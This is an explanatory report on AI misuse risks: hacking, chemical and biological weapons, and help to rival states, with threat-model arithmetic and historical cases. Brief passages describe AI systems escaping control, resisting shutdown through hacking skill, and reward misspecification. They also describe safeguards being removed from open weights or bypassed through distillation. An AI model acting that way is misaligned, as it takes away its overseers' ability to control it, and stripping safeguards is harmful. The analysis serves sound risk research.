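# AI security risks short of extinction: hacking, chemical and biological weapons, and help to rival states

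## What the security risks are, and the terms needed to discuss them

Artificial intelligence (AI) creates security risks when people can use it to attack others, or when it shifts military and intelligence power from one country to another. National-security analysts worry about three in particular. Hackers might use AI to disable essential services, for instance by breaking into an electricity company's control systems and cutting off a region's power in winter. Someone might use AI to help make a chemical or biological weapon. For example, a person with a grudge but no laboratory training might have a chatbot explain the steps and correct mistakes. AI might also strengthen a hostile state, for instance by helping its intelligence service sift through millions of intercepted messages, far more than its analysts could read.

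Help to a hostile state differs from the other two risks because the harm is less direct. Blacking out a region or releasing a poison harms people immediately, and nearly every government forbids it. Strengthening a rival leads to mass harm only through war or coercion, and who counts as hostile depends on who is speaking. In Washington the word mostly means China. *Converging Risks* (2026), a study by the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, reports that American officials see AI as a contest over computing power, models, talent, standards and supply chains, while Chinese officials see it as a way to modernise the economy and depend less on foreign technology. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, paid for the study.

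### Where the list comes from

Much of the current list of risks goes back to a workshop at the University of Oxford in February 2017. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) reported its findings, along with their own later research, in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. They looked about five years ahead and considered only deliberate harm, which excluded indirect dangers such as mass unemployment or a race in which competitors neglect safety. They sorted the remaining risks into three domains: digital security (hacking above all), physical security (mostly drones and other robots) and political security (surveillance and propaganda). Chemical and biological weapons had no domain of their own. Researchers trying to improve security had experimented with using AI for hacking, but Brundage, Avin and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that used it.

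Their general argument has held up better than some of their examples. Once an AI system can do a task, its owner can run many copies of it cheaply, and other people can often obtain it too. More people can then attempt a given attack, each can attempt it more often, and targets that once weren't worth the effort become worth attacking.

Governments took up the subject in November 2023 at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, where they named misuse, loss of control and cybersecurity among the risks of the most advanced systems. The summit also led to a recurring international survey of the evidence, to which more than 100 experts contribute. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), covered cyberattacks in one section and biological and chemical risks in another, alongside scams and manipulation. Drones no longer had a section. By then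 AI-aided hacking was no longer confined to the laboratory, and the report described criminal groups and state-linked attackers who used general-purpose AI in their operations.

They had no section on military advantage for rival states either. That worry entered the debate separately, through defence planning and trade policy, and the Federation of American Scientists traces it to great-power competition and the fear of technological surprise. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites two more assessments that appeared in July 2026: a preliminary report from a United Nations scientific panel, and the second version of a risk framework by the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI.

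### Catastrophe and extinction

A catastrophe is mass death or damage on a national or global scale, short of human extinction. An existential risk is a risk of extinction or of permanently losing humanity's future. People who discuss AI often confuse the two, although they differ in size and cause, and probably in timing.

In a hacking or weapons catastrophe, an AI system helps a person achieve an aim that the person chose. Most of the extinction scenarios that Bengio and colleagues review instead start with AI systems that escape human control and pursue aims nobody intended, perhaps because training rewarded an imperfect stand-in for the real goal. Experts disagree sharply about these scenarios. Some find extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the danger first.

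The categories overlap when risks are divided by cause. A person could deliberately set an AI system to escape control, and hacking skill is one of the abilities that would help a system resist being shut down. A test of hacking ability is therefore relevant to both kinds of risk.

Misuse comes first in time, because some of it has already happened. The danger from chemical and biological weapons is less visible, but in 2025 several companies added protections to new models after their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the time lacked the abilities needed for loss of control. That judgement goes out of date quickly, because it rests on evidence from before December 2025, and the length of task that AI agents (systems that carry out many steps on their own) could complete had been doubling about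 every seven months since 2019. Nobody can say with confidence how long after misuse a loss of control might occur.

The word "catastrophic" can also cover harms far smaller than extinction. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, was the first American law on the safety of frontier AI, according to the law firm Goodwin's briefing *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Under the law, a risk counts as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A bad rail crash can kill 50 people, who make up roughly one in 160 million of those alive.

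The numerical thresholds are low, but the definition is narrow in other ways. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or committed a cyberattack or a serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight". An attack on a hospital in which a gang steers the model step by step therefore seems to fall outside the definition, however many people die. The definition also excludes information that anyone could find in much the same form without such a model. This exclusion puts into law the idea of marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what already exists without it. Property includes intangible property, so destroyed data can count towards the billion dollars. The definition does not list help to a foreign army.

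### Who might do it, and what they lack

The Federation of American Scientists uses a rule of thumb from security analysis that threat equals intent multiplied by capability, so there is no threat if either is zero. AI mainly affects capability. Brundage and colleagues thought it might also affect intent, since a person who attacks through a machine can stay anonymous and need not face the victim. Their own example of military drone operators leaves room for doubt, because many operators develop post-traumatic stress even though they sit far from their targets.

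Lone novices who want to make a biological or chemical weapon may lack the scientific knowledge, equipment, legally regulated materials, and tacit knowledge they would need. Tacit knowledge is skill learned by practice that is hard to convey in writing. AI can explain the science and partly fill the role of an experienced supervisor who spots what went wrong, but it cannot supply a controlled chemical. The experts whom Bengio and colleagues consulted disagree about whether the remaining barriers are still high enough to stop novices. Hacking is different because the whole attack consists of software and messages, so an AI system may be able to carry it out as well as describe it.

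Criminal groups want profit and have money, organisation and some technical skill, but they are short of skilled labour. Brundage and colleagues pointed to spear phishing, in which a fraudster studies one victim and writes a message that seems to come from a friend or colleague. It works better than bulk fraud but takes hours of research. If software does the research and writing, a gang can send such messages in bulk, even in languages none of its members speaks. Mass death earns a gang nothing, so it is more likely to cause a catastrophe through an attack that does more damage than intended. NotPetya, destructive software that state hackers released in 2017, shows how this can happen. It spread by itself through connected networks and did damage far beyond its first target.

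Terrorist organisations span these categories. Unlike gangs, they may want mass casualties, and their technical skill depends on whom they can recruit.

A trained expert, such as a microbiologist, a chemist or a professional intruder, already has the tacit knowledge and often the equipment. The expert lacks time and fluency in neighbouring specialities, and almost never wants to kill. AI might give the expert more breadth. Bengio and colleagues describe AI "co-scientists" that can run specialised design software and laboratory equipment on a user's behalf, and they found little research on whether such tools add more to the danger from novices or from people with training. The answer would matter for policy, because malicious experts are very few but much closer to success than the many novices.

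States already have laboratories, intelligence services and staff, so AI helps them more by making their work faster and larger in scale than by giving them access to new capabilities. The Federation of American Scientists lists surveillance, command and control, hacking and the choice of military targets among the uses already under way. States differ in what they lack. Chinese developers are short of the most advanced chips because of American export controls, while some middle-sized powers hope that AI will make up for weak conventional forces. Unlike a suicidal individual, a state can be restrained by fear of retaliation, but only if the victim can tell who attacked. Governments sometimes hide their role by working through contractors, volunteers or loosely affiliated hackers, which also makes it harder to separate states from private groups.

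### Misuse, uplift and dual use

Misuse is harm that people deliberately cause with an AI system, as opposed to harm that the system causes unprompted. The term clearly covers hacking and weapon-making, but it describes help to rival states poorly, because a foreign army that uses a targeting program is using it as its makers intended. A developer's rules against misuse also can't restrain a government that trains its own model.

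Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with AI than with other available tools, such as web search. A chatbot that recites a textbook passage gives no uplift to someone who owns the textbook. Uplift also depends on the person, since an answer that helps a beginner may add nothing to what a virologist knows. Measuring uplift for real weapons would risk breaking national laws and arms-control treaties, and publishing the results could do harm. As Bengio and colleagues explain, researchers therefore often give volunteers harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. Readers then have to judge how close the resemblance is.

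Knowledge and tools are dual-use when they can serve both peaceful and harmful ends. A program that searches software for flaws, for example, can help a company repair them or an intruder exploit them. The offence–defence balance describes whether attackers or defenders gain more for the same money. Brundage and colleagues called AI dual-use in the same sense that human intelligence is. If they are right, AI researchers cannot avoid the problem just by declining to work on weapons, because the same skill is often both useful and harmful. A broad ban on AI that finds software flaws would also take it away from the people who fix them.

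### Models, and who can withdraw them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time, so which models qualify keeps changing. California's SB 53 uses a fixed threshold, defining a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later rounds of training. This measure is convenient but imperfect, because it leaves out the computing a model does when it is used. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains have come increasingly from letting models compute for longer before they answer, and from refinements after the initial training. The legislators required a state department to review the definition by January 2027 and every year after that, and they acknowledged that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks too.

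An AI model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that the model uses to turn a question into an answer. A company that hosts its model keeps the weights on servers it controls, and users reach the model over the internet. Every request passes through the company's systems, so the company can apply safeguards at several points. Safeguards are measures to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. The company can train the model to refuse, run classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers), and ban accounts. If it discovers a dangerous gap in these safeguards, it can change the model for all users at once or switch it off.

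An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Once someone downloads a copy, the developer can't delete it or force an update. Websites that distribute models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, can take one down, and Bengio and colleagues regard this as a real obstacle for casual wrongdoers. A determined wrongdoer will have kept a copy or will find one elsewhere. A downloaded model still has its training to refuse certain requests, but a person who can alter the model can remove that training. Classifiers and account bans no longer apply, because they operate on the developer's server and the user can run the model without it.

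There are strong arguments for openness. It lets researchers and firms without hundreds of millions of dollars study a leading model and adapt it, for example to a language that large companies neglect, and it lets a hospital keep patient data on its own computers. But a release cannot be undone, and in early 2026 Bengio and colleagues estimated that open models trailed closed ones by less than a year on prominent tests. If that holds, an ability available only behind safeguards today will probably be downloadable before long.

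Hosting a model does not fully contain its capabilities either. Thieves could copy the weights, although no confirmed theft had become public by December 2025. A competitor can also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but an outsider can attempt the same with only access to the model's answers. The resulting model lacks the original company's classifiers and account bans, so distillation matters most to people who worry about rival states.

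Capability research is work whose aim or effect is to make AI systems able to do more, so it includes some work meant to improve safety. A team that trains a model to follow instructions more reliably, hoping to make it safer, also makes it more useful to everyone who gives it instructions, including attackers. Doing capability research is a separate decision from releasing its results, since a company can build a powerful system and keep it in-house. Some of this research also happens outside the large developers. Bengio and colleagues mention outsiders who built extra software around finished models and reportedly drew out more hacking ability than testing before release had found. A restriction that applied only to training runs would not cover that work.

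## How analysts reason from a capability to a catastrophe

Analysts use threat models to judge how much harm might follow from an AI model's ability to explain a laboratory technique or find a flaw in a program. A threat model sets out who might attack, what they would have to do and what stands in their way. Many threat models treat an attack as a chain of stages, where failure at any stage ends the attack. For a weapon, the stages might be intent, planning, acquisition, production and delivery. Intent can count as a stage because a person who starts planning may give up.

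### What help with one stage is worth

As an invented example, suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of getting through each of the five stages, and success at one stage doesn't change the odds at the next. The chance of completing the attack is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If an AI system guarantees success at one stage, the chance rises to about 6%. If it instead raises the odds at every stage to 60%, the chance of completing the attack rises to about 8%. In this example, modest help at every stage raises the attacker's chances more than perfect help with one.

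The hardest stage also limits the overall chance of success. If an attacker has a 1% chance of producing the weapon, perfect help with the other four stages can't raise the overall chance above 1%. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, apply this reasoning to biological weapons. Chatbots help least with materials and tacit knowledge, so even a large gain at the stages that depend on information may barely raise the overall chance of success. They regard this limit as temporary, because laboratory automation and specialised design software are starting to weaken the practical barriers too.

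The stages of a real attack are unlikely to be independent, because a team that is good at one is probably good at the others. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all attackers are skilled and have a 90% chance of success at each stage, while the other half are unskilled and have a 10% chance. The average chance at any single stage is still 50%. But the skilled half complete all five stages 59% of the time and the unskilled half almost never do, so the overall average is about 30%, nearly ten times the 3% expected if the stages were independent.

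In this version, perfect AI help with one stage raises the average chance of success only from 30% to 33%, because skilled attackers rarely fail at that stage and unskilled ones still fail at the other four. A system that made every unskilled attacker as good as a skilled one would raise it to 59%. The most important question is therefore whether AI can replace general competence, and a test of one stage can't answer it.

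Analysts can allow for such links by estimating the chance at each stage only among attackers who have passed the earlier ones. In the example, those figures are 50% at the first stage, 82% at the second and about 90% at each later stage. Multiplying them gives the exact chance of passing every stage. Anterola and colleagues do this for biology, with separate estimates for each level of skill. However, the figures are hard to estimate for attacks that nobody has carried out.

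A simple chain can also make an attack look harder than it is. If the attacker has two independent ways to acquire what they need, each with a 50% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 75%, and the original 3% rises to nearly 5%. Anterola and colleagues think that acquisition and delivery may both offer such alternatives, though they leave the question open.

Analysts can partly check an estimate built up from separate stages by also asking specialists to score the plan as a whole. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, had specialists read attack plans that volunteers had written for a study at Amazon (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). The specialists scored each stage and, separately, the chance that the whole plan would end in mass casualties. If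 the stage scores multiply to far less than the overall score, the specialists presumably see the stages as linked, though both scores are still judgements about a plan on paper.

### Marginal risk

A chain gives the odds for one attempt. To get from there to the risk that a model adds to the world, analysts also need to know how many people will try and how much damage a success would do. Marginal risk is the expected number of successful attacks with AI, minus the expected number without it, multiplied by the harm from each:

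marginal risk = (attempts with AI × chance with AI − attempts without AI × chance without AI) × harm per success

Suppose that 100 people a year attempt some attack and each has a 0.1% chance of succeeding. The expected number of successes is 0.10 a year, or one every ten years. If AI makes each person 1.5 times as likely to succeed, the figure rises to 0.15. If AI also doubles the number of attempts, it rises to 0.30. AI adds 0.05 expected successes a year in the first case and 0.20 in the second, four times as many, although the uplift per person is the same. If each success killed 1,000 people, that would mean 50 or 200 extra deaths a year on average. Most years would have no successful attack, and a few would have 1,000 deaths or more.

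Uplift per person, which later experiments try to measure, is therefore only one term. Even a perfect measurement of it would leave the number of attempts unknown. Attempts might increase because a chatbot makes an attack seem feasible, or fall if would-be attackers expect the company to read their conversations. Harm per success can also change if, for example, AI lets a gang take on a bigger target. The two estimates in the subtraction, with and without AI, then need different harm figures.

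*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) argues that evaluators should report uplift separately for each kind of attacker, because it varies from person to person. Insiders, for instance, can bypass checks on identity and authorisation. States may gain little relative to what they can already do, but a small improvement could still matter more in absolute terms.

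A large relative gain in the chance of success can sound alarming yet add fewer expected successes than a small one. If the chance for each of 1,000 novices rises tenfold, from 0.001% to 0.01%, that adds 0.09 expected successes, while raising the chance for each of ten experts from 10% to 12% adds 0.20. With 10,000 novices, the novices would add more, at 0.9. An analyst needs to know roughly how many malicious people of each kind exist to say which group deserves more attention.

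*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models the risk from nine kinds of hacking attack. Each model has four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage. For one kind of attack, nine security specialists estimated how each factor would change as AI systems got better at two standard hacking tests. Language models playing the part of specialists supplied estimates on a larger scale. In seven of the nine models, expected harm was higher with the AI systems of 2025 than with little or no AI, and no single factor accounted for most of the increase.

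The human specialists' estimates varied much more for the quantities (attackers, attempts and damage) than for the probabilities. Expert opinion therefore gives the least guidance on the quantities, which uplift experiments also leave out. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers.

Anterola and colleagues then estimated the total harm in dollars. They started with an estimate that cybercrime would cost the world about $500 billion a year without AI, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, so the choice of baseline alone can change the result thirtyfold. Under their central assumptions, public access to a model with the hacking ability of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would add about $68 billion a year. They chose illustrative values for many of the inputs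 and counted no benefit to defenders from AI.

About 73% of that total comes from phishing, fraudulent business emails and common malicious software. These crimes are numerous and mostly small, and none comes near a catastrophe, so a large expected loss is weak evidence of catastrophic risk. The expected loss can also be small even when a rare disaster is possible, so an analyst who cares about catastrophe needs to know the chance of very bad outcomes as well as the expected loss.

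The total also depends on who can use the model. Anterola and colleagues multiply the added harm by an exposure factor, which they set at 1 for public access through a company's servers. Access for vetted customers only would score lower, and open weights could score higher. To bring the added harm down from $68 billion to $1 billion a year, restrictions would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level. That percentage is only as reliable as the $68 billion estimate, but the same capability can carry very different risks under different release policies.

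They gave no total for biology. Analysts can compare estimates of hacking risk with breach reports and with tests on simulated networks, but there is almost no modern record of sophisticated biological attacks. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* tries to compensate with a simple model that combines historical cases, expert judgement and reference-class forecasting, which estimates the odds of a rare event from how often broadly similar events have happened. The model lets critics see which assumption to dispute, but there are too few attacks to confirm its estimate.

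### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Most of the calculations so far treat defences as fixed, although defenders can use AI too. They are also a rather poor fit for the third risk, help to rival states, because a state that builds up its forces isn't making one of a hundred independent attempts. To address both problems, analysts borrow from an older theory about war.

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, asked why states that want only to be safe still end up threatening one another. The dilemma is that steps which make one state more secure tend to make others less so. He argued that its severity depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether a state can prepare to defend itself in ways that look different from preparing to attack. These two variables give four possible worlds. The most dangerous is the one where attack has the advantage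 and the two kinds of preparation look the same, and the safest is the one where defence has the advantage and they can be told apart.

Offensive and defensive uses of AI-aided hacking are hard to tell apart, because software that finds flaws can be used to fix them or to exploit them. Spying on another country's networks to learn what it is planning can also look just like preparing to disable those networks.

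The first variable is harder to define. Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, defined it by comparing what an attacker must spend to take territory with what the defender has spent on its forces. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, pointed out that this ratio can change when both sides spend more. For example, a wall along half a border is nearly useless because an attacker can walk around it, so doubling its length to cover the whole border far more than doubles the protection it gives.

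They found the same pattern in a simple model of software flaws. A zero-day is a flaw that an attacker knows about and the people responsible for the software don't. Suppose a program has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds and repairs D, each searching at random. The attacker's expected number of zero-days is

A × (N − D) / N

Equal improvements in both sides' tools help the attacker at first and the defender later. If there are 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker can expect 9 zero-days, because the two searches rarely overlap. The expected number rises to 25 when each side finds 50, then falls to 9 when each finds 90 and to zero when each finds all 100.

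Garfinkel and Dafoe simplify their model by assuming that nobody adds new flaws during the search, that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, and that finding a flaw is equivalent to repairing it. If programmers keep writing flawed code faster than defenders can search it, the decline may never come. If both sides use similar AI tools, they may find the same flaws, which would favour the defender.

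The pattern also doesn't hold for every weapon. In a simple missile-defence model that Garfinkel and Dafoe discuss, twice as many missiles get through if both sides double their missiles, and they doubt that a defender could ever deploy enough interceptors to reverse this. They left attacks with pathogens for later work. Bengio and colleagues cite one study suggesting that attack already has the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it, but one study is weak support for such an important claim.

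Other scholars doubt that anyone can infer the balance between offence and defence from a technology alone. Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, argues that the balance makes sense only for a particular operation, with a particular goal, between particular opponents. In her view, much of hackers' apparent advantage comes from their simpler goals and from badly managed defences. Her main example is Stuxnet, the malicious software that the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iranian centrifuges. By her estimate, it probably cost the attackers much more than it cost Iran, and it delayed the Iranian nuclear programme by less than three months. Besides breaking into the computers, the attackers needed to know how the centrifuges worked, and much of that knowledge was not stored on any computer.

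Slayton cautions that the attackers valued the result enough to find the expense worthwhile. An unfavourable cost ratio that might deter a criminal gang may not deter a determined state.

More recent writers on AI divide along similar lines. *Deception and Detection*, an article in *International Security*, argues that defenders have more to gain from automation than attackers, who depend on creative deception. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) treats the outcome as open, because it varies from tool to tool and depends on decisions about what to develop and release. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) questions whether it is useful to ask which side is ahead, since the aim in either case is to push the balance towards defence. That is sensible advice for a government choosing what to fund, but a government deciding whether to allow a release still needs some idea of who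 would benefit first.

### How long defences take

Even if defenders eventually gain more, attackers may have months or years before the defences are ready. In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) argue that defences take longer to prepare in biology than in hacking. Before any wide release of Mythos, companies such as Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used a private version to find and repair flaws in their own software. A few weeks' head start might have been enough. Vaccines, stockpiles of protective equipment and more resilient infrastructure take much longer.

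Defenders can in principle respond faster to a new hacking ability than to a new biological one, partly because a patch is easier to copy and distribute than a vaccine. Once a programmer has written a patch, every copy of the program can download it within days. A vaccine has to go through trials, and then factories must make a dose for each person and somebody must administer it. A company that discovers a dangerous hacking ability in its new model can therefore give defenders early access and delay the public release by a month or two. The same delay for a dangerous biological ability would achieve little unless governments had started preparing well before.

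The risk also depends on how quickly an attacker can act. Someone who learns of a software flaw may be able to use it the same day, while a would-be poisoner still has to acquire materials and make something. That delay gives the police and intelligence services more time to intervene, which offsets some of the defenders' disadvantage in biology unless the attacker already has a laboratory.

The optimistic case for software defence depends on owners installing patches, and they often don't. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes this point about Garfinkel and Dafoe's result, which assumes that defenders keep investing. Leading technology companies probably will, but many other organisations won't or can't. A hospital may depend on a scanner whose manufacturer no longer updates it, and a water company may be unable to restart a control computer without interrupting the supply.

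In the model of software flaws, if the defender still repairs only 10 of 100 flaws while the attacker's tools improve, the number of usable flaws keeps rising. An attacker who finds 10 flaws can use 9 of them, as before. One who finds 50 can use 45, and one who finds all 100 can use 90. The later phase in which defenders catch up never arrives. A patch that other users install can even put the hospital at greater risk, because attackers can study the patch to learn where the flaw was.

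For such systems, the lead time is the time the owner takes to replace the equipment. This can be many years, which is closer to the time needed to develop a vaccine than to update a browser. The useful distinction is therefore between defences that people can copy and install quickly and defences that need new physical equipment, and both kinds exist in hacking and in biology. Some biological defences are partly software. Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests by computer, and they could probably update the screening program much faster than anyone could develop a vaccine.

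Slayton's argument implies that old equipment alone does not make physical destruction easy. An intruder who gets into a water company's network still has to understand the plant to do lasting damage, and Stuxnet suggests that gaining this understanding is expensive. Locking a hospital out of its records requires no such understanding. Neglected systems are therefore easier to disrupt than to physically destroy, unless AI also supplies the engineering knowledge that Stuxnet's makers had to gather through spies.

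## What past attacks and weapons programmes show

Past attempts to make weapons are a starting point for estimating an attacker's chance of success. A few religious groups, terrorists and governments have tried to make chemical or biological weapons, all without modern AI. Hacking has a much longer record, and two outbreaks of malicious software in 2017 show roughly how much damage hackers could do before modern AI.

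### Attempts by small groups

In the autumn of 1984, 751 people in The Dalles, Oregon, fell ill with salmonella poisoning. *A large community outbreak of salmonellosis caused by intentional contamination*, a medical study, linked most of the cases to ten restaurants. Followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, who had a commune nearby, had contaminated the salad bars, hoping to keep voters at home during a county election. Forty-five people went to hospital and nobody died. The nurse who ran the group's medical work had enough skill to work with salmonella, which ordinary laboratories handle every day. Health officials at first blamed food handlers, and the truth came out about a year later, when the commune was collapsing.

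Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had far greater resources. It had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, and came to believe that it should hasten the apocalypse its leader had predicted. As Bleek recounts in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, the cult tried several times between 1990 and 1993 to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax in and around Tokyo. Nobody seems to have fallen ill, not even the members who accidentally exposed themselves. Bleek thinks the most likely explanation is that the cult never had a harmful strain of either.

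Much of what outsiders know about these failures comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. It drew on interviews with leading members of the cult, some of them on death row. The head of the biological programme had trained as a virologist and had little experience with bacteria. Cultures became contaminated, and leaders exaggerated their progress to please the guru. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the same research, blames the cult's bungling about as much as the difficulty of the task. He also thinks that other obstacles would probably have stopped the cult even if it had overcome the first ones. The case therefore can't show which obstacle mattered most.

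The cult's chemists did better. They made the nerve agent sarin and released it in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo underground in 1995, killing 20 people, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). The Tokyo attack alone killed 13 and injured more than 5,500, Zanders reports in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. Even with a nerve agent in a crowded, enclosed space, the cult killed far fewer people than it wanted to.

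The Japanese police were slow to act against Aum, but they disrupted its weapons work almost by accident. In 1990 they arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The cult expected a raid to follow and dismantled its weapons facilities, which the police didn't yet know about. It resumed the biological work in 1992. Fear of discovery can evidently delay a secret programme considerably, even when investigators are looking for something else.

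The anthrax letters sent to American journalists and politicians in 2001 killed five people. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a government biological weapons researcher, was solely responsible, but he died before any trial and some people still dispute the finding. If the FBI was right, a trained insider produced a deadly biological weapon, which a wealthy cult had failed to do. Bergen (2026), writing for West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, points out that an untrained gunman killed 49 people in an Orlando nightclub in 2016, about ten times as many as the letters did. Terrorists have easier ways to kill, so biological attacks may be rare partly because terrorists choose other weapons.

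### Government programmes

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons. A year later it set up Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise and became the core of the largest biological weapons programme in history. Estimates of the programme's workforce range from about 25,000 to more than 60,000, depending partly on whether they include military laboratories.

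Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a political scientist at George Mason University, compared the Soviet effort with others in a 2014 book. *Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons*, a reader's extracts from the book, gives these figures:

| Programme | Duration | Estimated spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 60 years | $35 billion | Bombs filled with several established agents; work on engineered pathogens still exploratory |
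| United States | 27 years | $700 million | A small arsenal of bombs |
| Iraq | 20 years | More than $80 million in the last five years | Ineffective bombs |
| South Africa | 12 years | More than $30 million | Poisons for assassination |
| Aum Shinrikyo | 6 years | About $10 million | No working weapon |

Money and staff didn't guarantee success, perhaps partly because knowledge was hard to move, even within a single state. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes how Soviet planners sent an anthrax weapon designed in Russia to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The factory received samples and extensive written instructions but took five years to produce the weapon. Its staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only after the designers came to work beside them, and adapting the process to the new site took three more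 years of experiments. *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, another study of a Soviet plant in Kazakhstan, similarly concludes that money, recipes and equipment are not enough.

However, these comparisons use a military standard of success. An army wants a weapon that it can make in bulk, store and rely on in battle, whereas a terrorist may settle for much less. The Soviet programme also did eventually produce lethal material, and in 1979 an accidental release from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed at least 68 people, more than any of the terrorist attacks described above. Still, the Soviet experience shows how slowly a well-funded organisation can learn, even with experts on hand to teach it.

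### How chemical and biological weapons differ

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led the Aum study, attributed the cult's uneven results to the different skills that biological and chemical weapons require. He said biology requires "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab", while a properly trained person can follow the recipe for a chemical weapon. According to the CNAS report, Aum could also buy the equipment and materials for its chemical work on the open market.

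Governments have since made those purchases harder. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires its members to declare and restrict trade in listed precursors, the ingredients of chemical weapons. It also gives international inspectors access to chemical plants. These controls suit chemicals because a larger attack generally needs more material, and a large order can attract attention. Organisms multiply, so the quantity someone buys is a weaker guide to the harm they could do. The treaty against biological weapons also has no inspectors. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wants to add them, partly because the prospect of an inspection can disrupt a secret programme, as the land-fraud arrests disrupted Aum's.

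Chemical attacks also cause local damage. The Islamic State, which had some 30,000 fighters and ruled a population larger than New York City's, made mustard gas between 2015 and 2017, but only at low concentrations. An earlier group, al-Qaeda in Iraq, set off chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007, but the former CIA officer who ran operations against that network told Bergen that the blasts, not the chlorine, killed the victims.

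A contagious disease, by contrast, can spread far from the original attack because each infected person can infect others. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives this as a reason to worry more about engineered pathogens than about conventional weapons. None of the terrorist attacks described above used a disease that spreads easily from person to person, so the worst biological scenario has no terrorist precedent. Natural pandemics are the best available guide to its scale, and COVID-19 killed millions of people.

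A hypothetical example shows why many analysts worry more about biological weapons even though terrorists have had more success with chemical ones. Suppose a chemical attempt has a 10% chance of killing 20 people, and an attempt to start a pandemic has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing a million. The expected death toll is 2 for the chemical attempt and 10 for the biological one. But a few dozen past attempts would almost certainly include no pandemic, so analysts couldn't use them to check whether the 1 in 100,000 figure was right.

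### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that hands-on skill has been the main barrier to biological weapons and that AI does little to remove it. Written instructions contain only what their authors could put into words. People have skills they aren't aware of, and teams have shared skills that are largely lost when their members separate. People also have to adapt instructions to the equipment and supplies at each site. A novice who asks an AI system for help can't tell which parts of the answer are wrong.

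*Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) also stressed management and secrecy. People who must hide their work can't discuss it freely, so they learn more slowly. A chatbot might ease this problem somewhat, because a conspirator could consult it without recruiting another person. However, the company running it might notice.

Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of RAND, an American research organisation, take the opposite view in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), arguing that safety assessments are wrong to treat tacit knowledge as a dependable barrier. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a University of Virginia researcher's commentary on their paper, they break such knowledge down into separate abilities, many of which an AI model could describe. By their definition, knowledge stops being tacit once somebody puts it into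 words.

Brent and McKelvey's main historical example is a Norwegian far-right terrorist who built a bomb in 2011. He had no formal scientific training and worked alone, learning from online sources and solving unexpected problems himself. They consider his chemistry more complex than the laboratory work of handling animal viruses. They also point to efforts to write down, step by step, how scientists construct viruses. Through conversations with three AI models from 2024, they found that the models could accurately guide a user through reconstructing a virus.

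The Norwegian case is strong evidence that difficult technical work doesn't always require a teacher. It is weaker evidence of how often such attempts succeed, because one success doesn't show how many other people tried and gave up. It is also a weak test of whether people can learn biology without a teacher. Danzig's explanation of Aum already implies that chemistry is easier than biology to learn from instructions, so people on either side of the dispute could have expected the bomb-maker to succeed.

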